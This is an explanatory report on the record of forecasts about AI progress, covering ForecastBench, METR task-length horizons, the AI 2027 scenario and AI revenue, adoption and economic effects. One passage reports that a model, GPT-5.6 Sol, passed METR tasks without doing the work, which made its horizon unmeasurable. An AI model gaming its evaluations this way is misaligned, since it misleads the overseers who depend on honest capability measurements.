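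In a LEAP round that the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Superforecasters do not usually expect the fastest progress, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that their forecast did not reflect enthusiasm about AI. Many superforecasters wrote that the benchmark's design favoured AI, because many questions rewarded access to data and several systems got a new attempt every two weeks. One respondent said that one of the systems would eventually pass the mark by chance.

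AI systems reached the mark sooner than any of the three medians. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best, from a company called Cassi AI, was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. The institute tested whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate and got a p-value of 0.41, which means that a gap of that size would often arise by chance if they were. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with a tie but don't prove one, because a test with few questions can miss a real difference. The institute also warns that its comparison becomes less reliable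 each year after 2024.

The number of questions matters most for the market part of the score. *The copier line*, an analysis of the leaderboard's code, counts 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters and 521 from data series. Each group makes up half of the overall score, so one market question has about nine times the weight of one data question.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, makes a broader case against the parity claim. It mainly objects that the human score dates from July 2024 and comes from individuals who worked largely alone and rarely revised their answers. That probably understates what superforecasters can do when they work in teams and keep updating. It also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model was given, and questions whether the leading systems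 do much more than repeat the market. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026. Good Judgment expects a single new round to repeat the problem and wants a contest in which both sides keep updating.

Metaculus already runs something closer to that, with professional forecasters and AI systems answering the same new questions. Its tournament from January to April 2026 had 173 AI systems and 297 scored questions. The professionals finished ahead, but according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the scores were so close that the differences could be noise. Good Judgment had cited earlier rounds in which the professionals won by a large margin. The professionals and AI systems in these tournaments forecast at the same time, so a frozen baseline cannot explain why the gap shrank.

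## Forecasts of the length of task AI can complete

The length of task that AI systems can complete has no upper limit, unlike scores on MATH or FrontierMath, where forecasters had to guess when growth would flatten. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its first estimates of this length in March 2025. They cover models from 2019 onwards and lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Forecasters therefore had a measured exponential trend, which Hypermind's participants lacked in 2021. But the trend seemed to have become steeper, so forecasters had to decide which part of it to extend.

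### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years of experience to attempt them, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. An AI agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.

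Let *t* be the length of a task, *p* the chance that the agent completes it, *h* the 50% time horizon, and *b* a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* log(*h*/*t*).

When *t* equals *h*, both sides are zero and the chance of success is 50%. For a success rate of 80%, the left side is log 4, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*). *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) notes that in August 2025 METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% and 25 minutes for 80%, a ratio of about 5.5. Both figures come from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not independent, and a model that improves only on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

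A two-hour horizon means that an AI has, on average, an even chance of completing tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and their success varies among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. METR likens the human times to those of a new employee or freelancer, because someone who already knew the project would be faster. When METR applied the method to other kinds of work, it found similar growth but very different levels. Horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter.

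### Why the newest values are uncertain

In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). The first four rows of the table come from that revision. The last row is a later measurement reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
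| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals are wide for the longest horizons because METR has few long tasks. Even the enlarged set had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on five of them and estimated the rest. The estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% in the revision, mostly because the tasks had changed. One of the researchers who developed the method, writing for METR, admitted having no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

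Small choices in the analysis also matter more as fewer tasks remain hard for the models. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) acknowledged that even the enlarged task set was nearly used up. In May, METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people that long.

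Cheating made horizons even harder to measure in June, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to pass tasks without doing the work. METR estimated its horizon at about 11 hours if those runs counted as failures, about 71 if they were left out, and more than 270 if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. In the same month, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities, though the results looked roughly in line with the trend.

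On November 20, 2026, METR published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The group had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. The times people need for these tasks are still mostly estimates. The models did much worse on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful.

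### Which line to extend

METR's first report estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. The January 2026 revision made the speed-up look larger. A forecaster could start from five hours, roughly Claude Opus 4.5's horizon in late November 2025, and extend each of METR's fitted growth rates for the 13 months to the end of 2026.

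| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Horizon, end of 2026 | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours | 196 days | 20 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 26 hours | 131 days | 41 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 62 hours | 89 days | 110 hours |

All six figures extrapolate from trends, and the highest is more than five times the lowest. A longer record is less sensitive to a few unusual models, but a recent one is more relevant if conditions have changed. They had, because AI companies had begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from large numbers of automatically graded attempts, and METR's tasks are the same kind of automatically graded task.

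People drew opposite conclusions from this. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had thought reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by the summer of 2025, but GPT-5's horizon was little more than two hours. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put that year's doubling time at 135 days, so progress was faster than before but without the large jump. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January revision, forecast that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, on the grounds that companies could multiply their spending on reinforcement learning quickly only while it was a small part of their budget. This could cause a slowdown, but METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no sign of one yet.

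Part of the apparent speed-up may come from the way METR measures time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes the 228 tasks and finds that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in 2023 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had one of about an hour two years later, so models passed through the easy range during the years when growth sped up. If that explained the whole speed-up, though, growth should have slowed again once models were past that range.

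The growth rate seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable. A consistent error in those times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of growth at the November rate. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which remains untested.

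The choice of trend line makes more difference for forecasts further into the future. METR's original extrapolation reached a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. If the horizon is about 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches 167 hours around the middle of 2027.

### Cotra's forecast of 24 hours

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in AI Digest's survey and now works at METR, published forecasts for 2026 on January 14. She started from the long-run trend, which implied a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of the year. Since the recent rate might be faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Her median implied a doubling every 175 days, so she had adjusted only slightly from the long-run trend towards the recent one.

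In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra did not take the figure literally, but she noted that the model had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in the set that take people more than eight hours. With ten months left in the year, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 35 hours even at the 196-day doubling time, well above her median. It would reach about 60 hours at the 131-day rate and about 130 at the 89-day rate. In early March she wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year if anyone could still measure it.

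Her second guess may have been too high. If the working week in METR's November results is a 50% horizon, the horizon was close to 40 hours with six weeks of the year left, at the top of her original range. The comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks and may not have measured the strongest models. But she had more than quadrupled her forecast after one measurement with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Forecasters who underreact to a trend can overcorrect when one noisy measurement lands above it.

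### The LEAP panel and the 80% horizon

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring survey, asked its panel to predict the record 80% horizon at the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes already exceeded the public's prediction. The other two predictions would also be too low if the record rose by another 13% in the remaining seven months, which would take about five weeks at METR's slowest growth rate.

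Every group predicted some change. The superforecasters' median implies 1.2 doublings in the 255 days after the survey opened, or one every seven months, which matches METR's original trend. The experts' median is almost the same. Doubling every 131 days would have given 5.8 hours, and doubling every 89 days would have given 11 hours. The panel as a whole therefore forecast as if it had extended the older trend, whether or not many panelists made that calculation.

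One commenter on *METR Time Horizons* had pointed out that time horizons at 80% success, unlike those at 50%, seemed to have returned to their earlier slope after o3. Another suspected that measurement noise had inflated the newest 50% figures. But Mythos Preview doubled the 80% record in a single step.

The panel's longer forecasts are harder to defend. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to manage tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. Getting from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings. If each answer means the middle of the year, superforecasters expected one doubling every 11 months and experts one every 21 months, so both groups expected growth to slow sharply soon after the end of 2026. Starting from Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours at about the end of January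 2027 even at the old rate of one doubling every 196 days. AI may have reached eight hours already. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, a 50% horizon of a working week corresponds to roughly eight hours at 80%.

Experts expected more progress than superforecasters on every AI question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but here the superforecasters expected more. They had also raised their estimates of AI's importance by 2040 more than the experts had. The superforecasters' most common choice for the most likely outcome was "technology of the decade" in the summer of 2025 and "technology of the century" by the spring of 2026. Forecasting Research Institute staff also asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that outperforms a strong professional at nearly all non-physical work at a comparable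 cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Whatever makes the panel's forecasts of task length too low affects experts at least as much as people with a tournament record.

### AI 2027 and its grading

The best-known forecast of very fast growth is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding and then far surpasses human abilities, all during 2027. Kokotajlo and his coauthors expected the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

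One argument for this is that an AI able to do everything a person can would have no limit on the length of its tasks, so the curve must eventually shoot upwards. Cotra's related argument is that a one-hour task is almost impossible to split among several people, but a years-long project usually consists of many pieces that each take a few weeks. An AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to manage projects of almost any size. She doubts this will fully work, because breaking up a large project well is itself a long task.

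These forecasts are very sensitive to how quickly the doubling time shrinks. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at 1.5 hours and has to reach a working year of 2,000 hours, which takes 10.4 doublings, and the first doubling takes four months. The whole rise takes 42 months if every doubling takes four months, 33 months if each takes 5% less time than the last, and 27 months if each takes 10% less. According to METR's researcher, changing this one setting in the AI Futures Project's model can move the arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2050. Few data points are available for estimating this setting.

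The horizon curve that accompanied the scenario was at least 2.7 times too high for the end of 2025. It showed an 80% horizon of four hours at that point, but the record was still only 1.5 hours the following April. A commenter in tdo's thread had pointed out the four-hour figure in August 2025, when GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened and found that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace overall. On SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, Lifland and Kokotajlo had expected a rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Progress on the 80% horizon was 66% of the pace in the published curve and 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind it. The two figures differ because the published curve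 contained an error. The lower figure is the fairer grade, since readers saw only the published curve. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added that, with more data, the overall pace looked more like 75%.

In the scenario, the year of rapid takeoff runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. These dates assume a constant pace, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

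Their own forecasts have moved in both directions. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland had shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also decided that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one year instead of three. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his rate.

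A larger revision followed in November. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up research at the company. Cotra (2026) explains the finding in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. An internal index of capabilities had risen about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before, and the investigators attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Because some of the progress comes from growth in computing power, algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Experiments also need computing power, which people cannot speed up by working faster. Using a simple model, Cotra estimates that researchers would need to be working four to nine times as fast, and perhaps ten times, since each new idea is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally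 report a speed-up of about 12 times.

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before the update, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that speed-up by November. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning a system that a company would prefer, working alone, to the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before the report, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance of this before 2029. The evidence behind the revision is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR's estimate of the speed-up at the company ranged from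 1.3 to 3 times.

Other data from inside AI companies suggest the opposite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures OpenAI and Google published on their models' performance on their own employees' work. At 80% success, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam's estimates from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, and the *AI 2027* curve was more than 110 times as long. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied.

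Naam's comparison has weaknesses, some of which he discusses. He did not have METR measurements for these models, so he inferred them from a general index of test scores. Real work may also include impossible tasks, and if more than a fifth were impossible, even a perfect system would never reach 80%. Even so, slow growth was the wrong forecast for METR's horizon in 2026 but may have been the right one for the length of real projects that AI can handle. Anthropic's models could be far ahead of its rivals' on real projects, which would reconcile METR's report with Naam's figures, but the company has not published comparable data.

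## Forecasts of AI revenue, use and economic effects

Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google suggested that AI can complete much shorter real-world tasks than METR's tests imply. If usefulness lags behind test results, expecting little change may work badly for forecasting what AI can do but well for forecasting its use and economic effects.

In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts about AI from Metaculus users, covering periods from six months to more than six years ahead. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They had been slightly too optimistic about economic indicators, but that error could easily be due to chance. More recent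 forecasts of AI companies' revenue, however, have been far too low.

### AI companies' revenue

The AI enthusiasts who took AI Digest's survey at the end of 2024 also forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for the end of 2025. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current monthly pace. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Seven people who answered Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues* (2024) had a median forecast of $15.7 billion and gave a one in four chance of more than $29.8 billion. Cotra forecast about $17 billion.

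Part of the error came from the survey, which listed the companies' current revenue as $4.7 billion. OpenAI's portion of that figure dated from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the total for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that she first suspected she had misread the question, because the companies' total revenue over 2025 came close to her $17 billion forecast. She then concluded that she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate, which carried the error in that figure into her forecast. Other respondents probably did the same, since only two of the 33 who explained their answers were clearly thinking of revenue for the whole year.

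The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from the correct starting figure would have given $21.8 billion. Actual revenue would then have been 1.4 times the forecast instead of 1.9 times, so the outdated starting figure accounts for roughly half of the miss. Epoch AI attributes more of the miss to low growth forecasts, because many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which gives at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting figure.

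Status-quo anchoring does not explain the other half very well. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 3.1-fold during 2024, from $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion. The median respondent therefore expected slightly faster growth than the year before. But revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025, and extending the 2024 trend from the correct figure would have given a forecast of only about $20 billion.

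Revenue growth sped up again in 2026, and most forecasts were again too low. Besides the two larger companies, two of the forecasts cover xAI, whose revenue was too small to make much difference.

| Forecaster | What they forecast | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest median | Three companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027* | Largest company, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
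| LEAP superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $105 billion by August |
| Cotra | Three companies, end of 2026 | $110 billion | $105 billion by August, without xAI |

The *AI 2027* figure is the most surprising, because that scenario predicted faster progress on software tests and task length than occurred. Todd, who compares the figure with Anthropic's revenue, still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. Cotra called her $110 billion forecast roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the starting figure of $30.5 billion. Fivefold growth would have given about $150 billion. Todd himself forecast $225 billion for the end of 2026, and in October he thought this was his only forecast that might turn out too high.

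The companies' own managers were cautious too. According to Epoch AI, reports to investors suggested that OpenAI was budgeting for 2.2-fold revenue growth in 2026 and Anthropic for fourfold at most. By the end of July, Anthropic had reportedly grown from $9 billion to $65 billion, a sevenfold increase in seven months. Epoch AI had also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth slowed in July 2025, to sevenfold a year, but the company more than tripled its run rate in the first quarter of 2026. Outsiders had earlier treated such companies' projections as hype. Palazzolo and Efrati's *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously* argued that the figures might have sounded crazy six months before, but no longer did once Anthropic had gone from $1 billion to $4 billion within the year.

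Extending the revenue trend has also produced a forecast that was too high. *When will OpenAI's revenue run rate exceed $10B?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who noted in 2024 that OpenAI's run rate had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024. He wrote that if this continued, the run rate would reach about $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025. It was about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024. Some of the error is arithmetic, since doubling every six months from $2 billion gives $6.3 billion at the end of December and $10 billion only in April 2025. Growth also slowed slightly. The trend would have reached $16 billion by August 2025, when OpenAI's run rate was $13 billion.

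You and Bye suggest that revenue jumps when models cross some threshold of usefulness. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022, and ChatGPT raised that to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023. Growth then slowed to about threefold a year. The 2026 surge may have a similar cause, because coding agents became much more useful around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. On this account, a long exponential trend is a series of S-curves, and a forecaster needs to know when the next one will start. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, then took about four months to double again. This may be the first sign of flattening, though You and Bye warn that the dates and figures are too uncertain to take literally. Anthropic's total also looks larger by comparison because it counts the full price of sales through cloud providers, while OpenAI counts only the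 part it receives.

### Use at work

Forecasts of how much people would use AI at work were also too low, but by less. LEAP asked what percentage of US work hours generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code, would assist. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* gives the experts' median forecasts as 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. Todd gives the figure for the end of 2025 as 5.7%, so the experts' median was 30% too low even though they were forecasting only about half a year ahead.

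Their longer-range forecasts look better. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey American workers every quarter for a tracker published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, which draws on that survey, shows that AI saved 1.6% of all work hours in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.2% a year later. That is an increase of about a third, which implies doubling roughly every 2.4 years. If the share of hours that AI assists grew at the same rate from 5.7%, it would reach about 10% at the end of 2027 and 24% at the end of 2030. The experts' medians are somewhat low by comparison, but much less so than the revenue forecasts. Todd's 12% for 2027 would require growth of about 45% a year.

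The number of users grows more slowly still. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) found that 54.6% of adults under 65 used generative AI, up ten percentage points in a year. Intensity of use has more room to grow. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), in more than 80% of occupations at least a fifth of workers use AI, but in only 40% of occupations do at least half of workers use it.

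Revenue more than quadrupled in a year, while the time saved at work grew by a third. The revenue comes from all over the world, whereas the survey covers American workers. Revenue also depends on how much each customer spends. A programmer who runs several coding agents all day uses far more computing than someone who asks a chatbot to redraft an email, but both would count in the survey as people whom AI helps at work. A forecaster who used either series to predict the other would have been badly wrong.

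Forecasts that people will adopt entirely new habits have tended to be too high. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, graded ten forecasts it made in 2025 as two hits, five partial successes and three misses. One miss was a forecast that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales coming from AI agents that shop for customers.

### How much AI speeds up skilled work

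In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial of whether AI makes experienced programmers faster. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economists expected a cut of 39%, and machine-learning researchers 38%. With AI, the tasks took 19% longer. After finishing, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

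Here a forecast of no change would have been closest, and the experts predicted too much change. But the trial was small, and it covered early-2025 tools used by people who already knew their code well. METR repeated it with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that the design had stopped working well, because many developers were withholding tasks they did not want to do without AI. Developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, since people were most likely to withhold the tasks on which AI helped most. By October 2026 it had concluded that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, so a forecaster who assumed the 2025 result would last would soon have been out of date.

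### Public concern

AI Digest's respondents also forecast what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The pollster Gallup asks this question every month, and about 0.4% gave such an answer in late 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. A forecast of no change would have missed by 0.2 points instead of 1.4.

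Epoch AI notes that some respondents forecast more than 5% because they expected job losses or worries about AI safety to break through. Others may have picked a small round number. Not everyone who expected very fast AI progress made this mistake. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its own staff, including Daniel Kokotajlo, did particularly well on this question compared with other respondents.

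The question is a crude measure of concern. In a poll of 1,000 people, the dispute is over whether six or 20 name technology, and someone very worried about AI may still name inflation as the bigger problem. Cotra, whose forecast was also too high, would prefer to track where AI ranks among issues. Still, the result counts in favour of anchoring on the status quo. The share had shown no rising trend to extend, and the forecasters seem to have assumed that the public would respond to AI progress as strongly as they had themselves.

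### Output and jobs

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts from economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public, surveyed from October 2025 to February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected US GDP to grow 2.5% a year by 2030, half a percentage point above the usual medium-run forecasts of government agencies and private forecasters.

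They expected this even though they did not think AI would stall. Respondents assigned probabilities to three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the moderate one, AI can do almost any freelance software job that takes an experienced person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61%, AI experts 62% and superforecasters 55%. METR found in November 2026 that AI can finish some software tasks that take a working week, so part of the moderate scenario already looks close.

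Even in the rapid scenario, which they gave a 14% chance, the economists forecast growth of only 3.5% a year. The United States last averaged that rate over a whole decade between 1992 and 2001. They expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of the fall, or ten million jobs, to AI. Their 80% interval for growth was wide, from 1% to 7%. Karger and colleagues calculated that the experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they had different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they had different views of how capable AI would become. Better forecasts of test scores would therefore not resolve the disagreement.

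The economists' written reasons closely follow the tournament method. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some used electricity, cars and personal computers as a reference class, because productivity gains came decades after each technology spread. Others pointed to the years it takes to build power plants and data centres, or to the lack of precedent for 10% annual growth in a rich country. Those who expected the most growth tended to base their forecasts on scientific breakthroughs, for which a base rate is much harder to find.

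LEAP's panelists were similarly cautious about jobs. In late 2025, only about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies had a year's experience or less, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected that share to stay close to 7% through 2040, and superforecasters expected it to recover to 10%. Both forecasts imply that AI's effect on junior hiring will be no greater in 2040 than it is now. The experts also expected the leading AI companies' value per employee to rise by only 40% between 2025 and 2030.

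So far, the forecasts of modest effects have held up. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI had not had a large effect on GDP or employment. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that productivity has grown faster in industries that use AI more, in both Europe and the United States. It does not claim that AI caused the faster growth, and it finds no clear link between AI use and employment.

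Young workers are a possible exception. Karger and colleagues review a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to that of other workers after the technology spread. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no greater at firms that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

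This is a weak test of the habit of expecting little change, because almost everyone passed it. Even Todd, who argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, wrote that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while. People who expect explosive economic growth in the 2030s made the same forecast for 2026 as people who don't.

### Promises with dates

Bold public predictions about AI have a worse record. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five predictions by September 2026. It counted one as correct, the prediction that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The four misses were about radiologists, computer code, AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and AI agents joining the workforce that year. The site's editors choose the loudest claims,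 so the one-in-five success rate is weak evidence about forecasts in general.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. He was combining two forecasts, one about how well a program would read scans and one about how hospitals would respond. Radiologists also advise other doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses, which a scan-reading program does not do. A forecaster with no view on the technology could have objected that hospitals rarely abolish a medical speciality within five years.

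The coding prediction was wrong more about timing than direction. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that, according to a securities filing, the company reached that level for its own code in September 2026. That was at most a year after his deadline, though Anthropic is an unusually favourable case. The delay fits Todd's rule of thumb that what AI company leaders expected in six months generally took six to 18. The Ledger's miss on AI agents may be similar, since coding agents produced a surge in revenue soon after the year ended.

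Driverless cars have arrived much later than companies predicted. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Neither happened. Waymo, which grew out of Google, now gives more than half a million rides a week, as Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Despite this record, California barred its cars from freeways in November 2026 after several entered a construction closure, and the company stopped freeway rides nationwide.

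Driverless rides have also compounded, however. Waymo reported 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024, so rides have grown at least fivefold in 27 months, doubling on average in less than a year. Forecasters who extrapolated from the broken promises of 2016 to 2019 would have expected much slower growth. Those promises were wrong about when growth would start, and some people who remembered them then missed how fast rides grew.

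### What sets the pace

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has scored his own dated predictions since 2018, distinguishes the speeds of new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the whole economy. He thinks many people wrongly assume all four are the same. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan base a broader argument on a similar distinction in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results a computer can check and on open-ended tasks.

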